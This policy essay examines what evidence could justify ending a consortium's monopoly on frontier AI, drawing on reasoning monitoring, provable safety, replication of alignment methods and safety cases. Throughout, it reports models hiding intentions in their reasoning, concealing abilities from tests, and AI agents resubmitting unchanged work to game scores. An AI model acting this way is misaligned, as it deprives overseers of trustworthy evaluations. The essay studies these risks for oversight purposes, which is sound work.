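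Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. Pachocki hopes to make written reasoning easier to monitor again and to combine it with monitoring of activations.

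Design choices can add to the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which needs less computing power for each prompt but leaves part of the reasoning outside ordinary language. Pachocki's list of causes doesn't include this technique, but a company under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to use designs like it. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. This added expense is another alignment tax, so a consortium whose case for opening development depended on written reasoning would need evidence that competing companies would pay it.

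### What a proof could guarantee

Tests and internal checks can miss a flaw, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. According to Finke's summary, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using interpretability to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned. They would then write the safety requirements as proof-carrying code, meaning a program that comes with a proof that it meets its requirements. Such proofs might rule out harmful outputs or put a limit on their probability.

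Extraction avoids the problem of completeness if researchers run the extracted program and discard the network. Any part of the network's behavior they missed would also be missing from the program. This might make the program less capable, but the proof would apply to the system people actually use.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. A guarantee has three parts:

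- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which defines the outcomes that count as safe;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, the specification might forbid an AI that controls a chemical plant from letting the pressure exceed a safe limit. The world model would describe the pipes, valves and reactions, and the proof would cover every sequence of actions in that model, including ones no tester would think of. Evaluation awareness would not undermine the proof, because the proof would not rely on how the AI behaved in a sample of tests.

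Proofs would also suit an international agreement. A proof can be very hard to find, but a short, well-understood program can check it. Rival governments could each run their own checker, so they wouldn't have to trust the consortium or the AI that found the proof. Not having to trust the AI would also ease the bootstrapping problem in Plan A, where possibly unreliable systems do much of the safety research.

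The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model and specification are right. A proof about the chemical plant does not cover a corroded valve that the model leaves out. For general AI, the world model would have to cover human psychology, biology, computer networks and other AIs. The specification would have to define harm with mathematical precision, including kinds that nobody has imagined. A rule against producing known poisons, for example, would permit a new one.

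The effect on the total risk is easy to calculate. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of catastrophe, assuming that the world model and specification are right. Let δ be the probability that either is wrong in a way that matters. The true probability is then at most:

ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion but δ is 1%, this limit is still about 1%. A stronger proof would barely lower the limit, and people would have to estimate δ from ordinary evidence.

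Supporters can reply that a written world model is open to inspection, unlike the billions of numbers in a neural network. Experts can criticise it, compare it with experiments and add safety margins where they are unsure. This advantage is greatest for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already understand well, and much smaller for an AI that may do anything a person can do on a computer.

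Finke takes some account of this in suggesting that, before an agreement is relaxed, developers would have to produce a class of provably safe systems that could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. He adds that many AI developers treat provable safety as out of reach. He also suggests a list of mathematical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems, whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe development. Governments could easily tell when mathematicians had solved them, but someone would first have to show that solving them was enough.

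If researchers developed such a class of systems, governments could let other developers build them while keeping opaque general models under the consortium's control. Each developer would have to supply a proof for its own system, since retraining or changing a system would invalidate its existing proof. Inspectors could check the proofs easily, but they would also have to confirm that each company was running the system it had proved safe.

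## Independent replication of alignment methods

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so most of the evidence for ending exclusive development will come from experiments the consortium ran on its own models. Replication means that an independent team gets the same result using the published method. It guards against error and fraud, as in most sciences, but it also helps show whether other developers can use the method without the consortium's help, as they will have to once exclusive development ends.

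### Three ways to repeat a result

An outside team can rerun the consortium's code, build its own version of the method from the written description, or apply the method to a model family with a different design and training data. Researchers call all three "replication", but they support different claims about ending exclusive development.

| What the outside team does | What success shows | Claim it supports |
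|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same starting model | The consortium reported a real result, not a lucky run | The consortium's own system is as aligned as reported |
| Trains a model from the written description alone | The description contains everything a competent team needs | Other developers can apply the method correctly |
| Applies the method to another model family | The result doesn't depend on the quirks of one model | The method produces aligned systems, up to the largest size tested |

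Rerunning the original code is the weakest kind of replication, because it repeats any mistake in the code. No kind of replication supports the claim that a world with many developers is safe, because the replicating teams would be volunteers and would not be racing each other.

Results can change a lot from one model family to another. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how much alignment training makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. The share of questions on which all the answers were alike was 28.5% for one Qwen model, 5.5% for a LLaMA model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. All three gave less varied answers than an untreated Qwen model, so the effect had the same direction in each family but differed in size. Because the untreated model was always a Qwen model, part of the difference for the LLaMA and Mistral models may come from the family and not from alignment training.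 A good replication needs an untreated version of each model it tests.

### A protocol for outside teams

A trial of the consortium's method could work as follows:

1. The consortium writes the method down. Before anyone tries it, the consortium also states which failures the method should remove, by how much, and in models of what size.
2. An outside body chooses five teams. Each works with a different model family and gets no help beyond the written text.
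3. Each team trains eight models from the same starting point. Four receive the method, and four receive an equal amount of ordinary safety training as a placebo.
4. The outside body replaces the models' names with random codes. Auditors then test all of them without knowing which ones received the method.
5. The outside body publishes every result, including those of teams that gave up.

Researchers have already automated part of the first step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made AI agents write up each training method before seeing any result. An AI monitor compared each write-up with the code and rejected any that left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the run.

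If the method did nothing, the auditors in each team's test would have only a 1 in 70 chance of rating all four treated models safer than all four placebo models. However, a method can work better than a placebo and still leave a model dangerous, so the treated models should also have to meet a standard set in advance.

Auditors may be able to tell which models received the method because those models refuse more requests. When Chen and colleagues' agents trained the open model GLM-4-32B, their best acceptable version scored 21.61 on the safety measure. Another version scored 48.02, but the researchers' rules excluded it because it refused too many harmless requests. Auditors should therefore test helpfulness as well as safety. After testing, they should guess which models received the method, since guesses much better than chance would show that the test wasn't blind.

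The auditors would need to agree on their procedures too. In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks to explore differences in their testing methods.

### How much five successes should count

Suppose that a method which really transfers to other developers succeeds with 90% of outside teams. If it works only for its inventors, each outside team still has a 30% chance of success, through luck or a lenient audit. When k out of n independent teams succeed, the odds that the method transfers are multiplied by:

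(0.9/0.3)^k × (0.1/0.7)^(n−k) = 3^k/7^(n−k)

Each success triples the odds that the method transfers, and each failure divides them by seven. If governments start at even odds, five successes out of five raise the probability to 99.6%.

That calculation assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. But the teams might all train on the same public data and use the same auditing software. Suppose there is a one in five chance that these shared tools have a flaw that would make a method that doesn't transfer look exactly like one that does. The table gives the probability that the method transfers, again starting from even odds.

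| Successes out of five | Independent teams | Teams that may share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 83% |
| 4 | 92% | 79% |
| 3 | 36% | 38% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 3.2% |

If the odds that a method transfers start out even, and there is a 20% chance that the replicating teams share a blind spot, then even twenty successes out of twenty would leave a 17% chance that the method doesn't transfer. More teams of the same kind would hardly help, because if the chance of a shared blind spot is s, no number of successes can multiply the odds by more than 1/s, which is 5 in this example. To get from even odds to 99%, governments would have to reduce s to about 1%.

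Having teams use different tools helps much more than adding teams. If three of the five teams used one set of tools and two used another, and each set had an independent one-in-five chance of a blind spot, five successes would raise the probability to 94%.

Unreported failures can distort the evidence even more than shared tools. If ten independent teams tried the method and the five that failed didn't publish their results, the public would see five successes out of five and put the probability that the method works at 99.6%. The correct probability, given five successes out of ten, is 1.4%.

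Teams may also share AI assistants. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers would then be confident of success when they had failed. Testing the assistants for sabotage does not address this, because an honest assistant that makes the same mistake for all five teams would pass. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), testers found no sabotage of safety research by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they note that a model might attempt it only when confident of not getting caught.

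### How often results replicate in other fields

Judging by other sciences, even odds may be a reasonable starting estimate that an alignment method's reported results will replicate. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large on average.

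The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers. Where the researchers could compare effect sizes, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. The papers described none of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the researchers to design a repeat without asking the original authors. Any consortium that plans to hand over a written alignment method could face the same problem.

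Replication succeeds somewhat more often in machine learning. In 2019, Edward Raff reported trying to implement the methods in 255 papers without using the original code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and did much better when the authors answered his questions. Anyone can rerun software under the same conditions, which is not possible with experiments on patients or mice.

These projects defined success differently, so the figures can't be used to rank them. They do suggest that governments should not start out nearly certain that an impressive new result will hold. If a government started at one in three instead of one in two, four successes from five independent teams would raise the probability that the result holds to 85% instead of 92%.

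### What is known for alignment

There is no comparable rate for alignment research. The closest evidence is a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which checked ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8%, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. A paper also can't cite a replication published after it. The pilot suggests that independent checks are uncommon, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

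In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the first major exercise of its kind between two leading developers. Anthropic ran its tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they did not exchange training methods. Each company relaxed some external safety filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

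*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models in most tests, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following developers' instructions when users tried to override them, but less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

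Anthropic's results supported OpenAI's earlier finding that its reasoning models did well on safety tests. However, each company could use only a public interface to the other's models. Bowman and colleagues could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning or test o3-pro, the flagship reasoning model. A Claude model scored the conversations, though usually without information identifying the model being tested. OpenAI's testers had developed some of their attacks against OpenAI's own models and then replayed them on Claude, which might have had other weaknesses. Both companies warn against precise comparisons.

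The exercise therefore shows that a rival can check claims about a finished model. It provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have used each other's training methods.

Chen and colleagues come closer because they tested training methods. Their automated researchers, AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For up to two days, the agents proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

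The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception they closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The researchers each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then repeated selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. This is evidence that the fixes also work on larger models, but the team that developed the methods also ran the repeats. The agents later worked on two much larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and reduced all ten failures together. They searched for new methods on these models, so the results show that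 the search works on other models, not that any one method carries over.

Several details suggest that an outside team might get smaller gains:

- The winning method was the best of roughly 150 for each failure, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.
- A method that the agents developed against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on one of them the model got worse.
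- The selected methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases. The check on general ability could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points.
- A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had simply resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to failures that nobody can measure with a benchmark, and that they did not test whether the gains survive lengthy further training on other tasks. The paper's title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, is better than the broader title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Even if every result replicated, the models would still misbehave. On a scale where 1 is safest and 10 is worst, the best method for Qwen2.5-72B lowered the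 average score only from 6.54 to 4.30.

### Why a monopoly makes replication harder

Anthropic has released the software for this research, so other teams can repeat the work on small models at little expense. They can't repeat the most relevant experiment, because it used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 fix that version, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The fix closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

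A consortium would create the same problem for every frontier experiment, because nobody else would have a frontier model to replicate on. Outside evidence would come only from models much less capable than those the consortium's claim covers.

The consortium could publish the method anyway, but that might spread dangerous capability. A complete description may reveal how to train the model as well as how to align it, and some methods serve both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and helped turn language models into commercial products. If the consortium removed the dangerous details, outside teams might fail to replicate the method because the instructions were incomplete, and governments could wrongly conclude that it didn't work.

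Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about hazardous information. This could stop a consortium from treating everything as secret. It would not help with a detail that is both dangerous to publish and necessary for the method to work.

### What each remedy gives up

The consortium could set up rival teams with separate data, tools and starting models. These teams would have access to frontier models and would not need to publish anything. MAGIC's scientists would already work in separate compartments, which might keep their mistakes independent. But the teams would share an employer, and probably much of their training and many of their assumptions, so the chance of a shared blind spot would remain high. They would also know things that the consortium never wrote down, so their success would support the method but reveal little about how well outsiders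 could apply it.

Outsiders could instead test the method on weaker models, as Chen and colleagues did. This is cheap and gives independent teams the most freedom, but it misses any failure that appears only in more capable systems, such as skilful concealment. It could also make a good method look bad. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74% of the methods used the model's own outputs for training, and such a method might need a capable model to work well. Testing at several model sizes would help, especially if the outside teams predicted the result at the next size before the consortium ran that test.

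Supervised access would bring outside teams into the consortium's facilities to work on its frontier models. AI companies began trying something similar in 2026 with embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess models from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

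Secrecy also weakens this remedy. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. The parties also discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That last rule would prevent one team from comparing the same method at two developers.

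An employee of METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, describes similar limits in a post on Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the answers, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could. Under such rules, an outside team might miss a shared mistake that a wider group would have noticed. If the consortium's engineers also helped the team run its experiments, a successful replication would be weaker evidence that outsiders could replicate the methods without help.

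Plan A proposes full research transparency. Planned Obsolescence explains that anyone could see roughly everything a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run, including training a model further. The models' weights would stay secured, even from the researchers. This option loses the least evidence, because critics could test the method on frontier models without asking permission. However, everyone would still use the same models and equipment, so a flaw in those could affect every result.

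Full transparency also fits Plan A better than it fits a monopoly. Plan A is meant to bring several companies to similar levels of capability, so letting them learn each other's methods would not defeat its purpose. If a consortium published everything, outsiders would know how to build its models, and only control over chips would stop them. The post concedes that companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States much of its lead over China.

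Even with full transparency, governments would have to let some independent developers build frontier models in their own facilities to learn how they behave. Before ending exclusivity for everyone, governments could license a few outside teams to train models slightly above the set level, in data centres that inspectors can shut down. At least one team should come from a country that distrusts the consortium, because it would have the strongest reason to report a failure.

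## Safety cases

Governments that had replications, track records and audits of a model's internals would still need to combine them into one decision. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Safety cases are new to frontier AI, but they have a history in safety-critical industries, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out. Nuclear power and aviation use them. Offshore oil began using them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that obeying a list of rules was not enough and that each operator should have to argue that its own platform was safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts six British industries that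 use them.

In these industries, the burden is on the operator to show that the system is safe. If the same rule applied to a consortium, its monopoly would continue until someone made a convincing case for ending it. An oil company has a reason to make a strong case because it wants permission to drill, but a consortium might deliberately write a weak one to keep its monopoly. Others should therefore be able to submit a case too, using the consortium's data.

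### How to build a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe if our staff use it for a year". It divides that claim into subclaims that would together make it true, and divides those further until evidence can directly support each one.

A safety case needs a rule that connects the evidence to the claim, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the argument. Suppose a model has failed 200 hacking exercises, and its developer claims that it can't break into a bank. The argument is that breaking into a bank is at least as hard as the exercises. A critic who rejects this argument can reject the claim while accepting every test result.

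The authors also state their assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model, and respond to known objections. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for an objection that would invalidate a step in the argument if it were true. In the hacking example, one defeater is that the model failed on purpose. The authors can refute a defeater, narrow the claim, or explain why the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

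Clymer and colleagues adapt this method to AI in six steps. Developers would:

1. describe the whole system, including the people and software around the models, and what they propose to do with it;
2. list the outcomes they must prevent;
3. justify their assumptions about the setting;
4. divide the system into smaller parts, such as one model and the filter that checks its output;
5. show that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself;
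6. show that the parts are also unlikely to cause one together.

If governments ended exclusive development, the system a safety case covers would include rival companies that hide their plans from each other, so their interactions would be the hardest thing to analyse. Clymer and colleagues want each case to cover a fixed period, with auditors who keep checking it and regulators who withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. That works for a model on a company's own servers, but governments might not be able to reverse a decision to open development to everyone.

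### Which arguments survive as AI improves

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for an AI system's safety into four types and compare the system to a robber who might steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any setting. A red team (people who look for ways to make a system cause harm) works out how a catastrophe could happen and designs harmless proxy tasks that test the same skills. If the system fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations, it probably can't do the harmful versions. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of this kind as practical and potentially very convincing, but poor at scaling to more capable systems, because a system able to do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. In 2024 they wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable"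 of causing a catastrophe. That has been harder to argue since AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions such as monitoring and isolation would stop the system, like a robber in jail.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims it reliably won't. Good behaviour in tests is not enough to show this, because real use differs from testing and a rare input may trigger a failure that no tester saw. The developer could try to show that the system isn't just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or that its internal states represent its actions as harmless. Clymer and colleagues think both approaches will probably need fundamental research advances.

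Deference means relying on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. It may become necessary once people can no longer understand what those systems produce. But a safety case based on deference still needs a separate argument that the advisers themselves are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types in this order as systems improve. A case for ending exclusive development would have to rely mostly on trustworthiness and deference. Inability would be enough only if the new developers' models were too weak to be dangerous, and then there would have been little reason to forbid them. Control depends on each new developer's precautions, which the consortium can't vouch for. None of the arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated got full marks for all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

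### A worked case for opening frontier development

The claim "Opening frontier development is acceptably safe" is too vague to prove. A usable version might be "For ten years, allowing up to twenty licensed developers to train models up to capability C will add less than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe." The limit of one percentage point comes from the earlier example, in which a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as opening would do good.

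The table divides this claim into five subclaims. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the subclaims above it are true.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | A possible defeater | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method produces aligned models up to C | Failure rates, correct predictions, audits of internals | Models hide a flaw from every check | 95% |
| Other developers can apply it | Replication by outside teams | The teams had unrecorded help | 90% |
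| They will apply it while competing | Size of the alignment tax, trial inspections | A cheap imitation passes inspection | 85% |
| Nobody goes above C | Monitoring of chips, capability tests | Better algorithms need too few chips to notice | 90% |
| Society can withstand misuse up to C | Tests of defences and access controls | Someone invents a new kind of attack | 90% |

In a safety case for ending exclusive development, a track record is evidence that the safety method makes ordinary failures rare. An audit of the model's internals is mainly a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Replication helps show that other developers can apply the method, but it doesn't show that they will.

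Multiplying the five probabilities gives a 59% chance that every subclaim is true. Certainty about the method would raise this only to 62%, whereas raising the chance that developers will use it from 85% to 95% would give 66%. A safety case for one model in one secure facility would need only part of the first row. A consortium could therefore spend years strengthening that safety case while barely strengthening the case for letting others develop frontier AI.

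A false subclaim breaks the argument, but it doesn't guarantee a catastrophe. Suppose the added risk is 0.1% if all five subclaims are true and 10% if any is false. The next table gives the total risk if each subclaim has the same probability of being true.

| Probability of each subclaim | Probability that all five are true | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.6% |

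Meeting the limit of one percentage point would require each subclaim to be about 98% likely. If a false subclaim meant a 50% risk instead, each would need to be about 99.6% likely. Few experts could justify that much confidence about the behaviour of companies that have not yet started work.

### How shared assumptions spoil the arithmetic

Different experts would probably assess each subclaim, and they might all rely on the same unchecked assumption. In the worked case, three of the five subclaims refer to C, so they depend on accurate measurements of what models can do. If models hide their abilities, the method was tested at a lower level than anyone thought, inspectors can't enforce the limit, and society has prepared for weaker attacks than it could face. If everyone assumed that the measurements were accurate but the chance of this was only 80%, the case would support the top claim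 with a probability of 47%.

Multiplying the subclaims' probabilities can also make a case look too weak. If experts assess each subclaim separately, and good inspectors would make several of them true at once, the chance that all five are true is higher than the product. It can't be higher than the chance of the least likely subclaim, which here is 85%.

Shared assumptions weaken a safety case most when several pieces of evidence support the same subclaim. Suppose the method has a 50% chance of being flawed. Behavioural tests, an audit of internals and a review of the track record would each miss 20% of flawed methods, and none would reject a sound one. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of flawed methods would pass all three checks, and a method that passed them all would have about a 0.8% chance of being flawed.

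Now suppose that half of the flaws each check misses are of the same kind, which a model conceals whenever someone examines it. Each check still misses 20% of flaws, but the three together miss about 10%, and the chance of a flaw after three clean results is about 9%. Anyone writing a safety case should therefore list the assumptions each piece of evidence depends on before multiplying the miss rates.

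Clymer and colleagues treat probabilities as optional. Leaving them out avoids false precision, but it also lets a reader accept five plausible subclaims without noticing that at least one may well be false.

### Safety cases in AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute did much of the early work on safety cases for AI. It helped write a template that developers can fill in to argue that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks. Its researchers have also sketched a safety case based on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. One of its main claims is that the setting where the AI is used can tolerate some errors. This may be true of a research department, but it would be much harder to show for twenty competing companies.

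Companies have started to use safety cases for decisions about training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is weaker than requiring a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

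卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the case and writes an objection report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company starts a plan to pause all affected training.

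The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the September guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a huge improvement on existing practice.

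### What outside reviewers found in one case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests on proxy tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

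Barrett and colleagues (2026) checked this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing a case that was unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they found serious gaps in it.

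Several terms in the top claim of Google DeepMind's safety case were unclear. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

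The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that did not require stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. In both accidents, ordinary checks failed to stop a single bad change from reaching an important system. A misaligned model with the same access might not need stealth to cause severe harm either.

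The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was hiding its abilities, which could have affected the tests of both stealth and situational awareness. If it was, two barriers to harm that looked separate could both fail. The reviewers declined to publish probabilities because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

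Barrett and colleagues judged Google DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for such a decision or had published it only as research. They had little contact with the company, which might have been able to fill some of the gaps. They attributed the problems more to the state of the field than to Google DeepMind. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which Barrett and colleagues consider the closest work to their own, involved more contact with the developer.

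Almost any case for ending exclusive development can be criticised for relying on models not understanding their own situation well. Developers are working to improve that understanding because it makes models more useful, so the case needs to specify what change in a model's behaviour would make it invalid. The worked case has a similar weakness, because every developer would have a commercial reason to want C raised.

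### The Nimrod crash and cases written to confirm a conclusion

In 2006, a Nimrod MR2, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but in his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They therefore treated the case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. A consortium with a long record free of disasters could easily make the same mistake.

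The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Clymer and colleagues cite, warns that people who write safety cases often leave out important dangers and that regulators may not notice. A well-organised safety case can make this worse, because a reader who checks every step may not think to look for missing ones.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to make evaluators concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose using both. Independent experts would write a risk case against the system. The two sides would then reply to each other over several rounds before the evaluators decided. Regulators would fund the experts so that at least as much skilled effort went into attacking the safety case as into writing it.

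OpenAI's objection report follows the same idea, but its author works for the company whose training run is at stake. Governments judging a consortium should pay outsiders to do this work instead. The review of Google DeepMind's case suggests that they could afford it. A case for ending exclusivity would need far more work, but even a hundred times as much would take a team of 33 only about a year.

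People paid to find defeaters can always find something. Barrett and colleagues listed unclear terms and breaches of the rules for writing a safety case alongside their more serious objections. If every unanswered objection blocked a decision, the monopoly would never end. Reviewers should therefore have to explain how each defeater would change the probability of the top claim, and governments should pay them the same whether or not they recommend approval.

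### The human judgement at the end

No test, audit or inspection removes the need for someone to judge whether a defeater matters. Officials can have all the right evidence and still explain it away because they want a particular answer. Plan A's list of ways it could fail includes decision-makers approving safety cases while underestimating the risks.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existence of a safety case used to be good evidence that somebody understood the system. It is weaker evidence when people work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through. The paper proposes testing the decision-maker's understanding. They would have to explain the case, reason with it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. They would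 also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

An examiner could, for instance, tell an official that all the replicating teams had used the same auditing software, and ask how much less likely that made the top claim. An official who couldn't answer would not be ready to approve the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues showed that such tests could be written for two scenarios, but have not yet tried them on anyone. The tests would also be better at detecting ignorance than bias, because an official can understand a case perfectly and still want it to succeed.

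A safety case can at least show governments which subclaims they disagree on. If one government put the chance that competing developers would use the method at 50% instead of 85%, the probability that all five subclaims were true would fall from 59% to 35%. The governments could then argue about inspections and penalties, which they can change, before returning to the harder question of whether the method works.

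## Scientific consensus

Few officials could judge for themselves whether an alignment method works, so most would rely on scientists. The Statement on Superintelligence and Scher and colleagues would both wait for a scientific consensus, but neither explains how to recognise one. People already use the term loosely. Scher and colleagues claim a broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, and part of their evidence is a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. By that standard, the same survey could show a consensus for ending exclusive development and a consensus against it.

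### Turning agreement into a test

Before consulting experts, governments would have to decide who counts as one, what question to ask them, what share must agree and how to record the views of those who don't.

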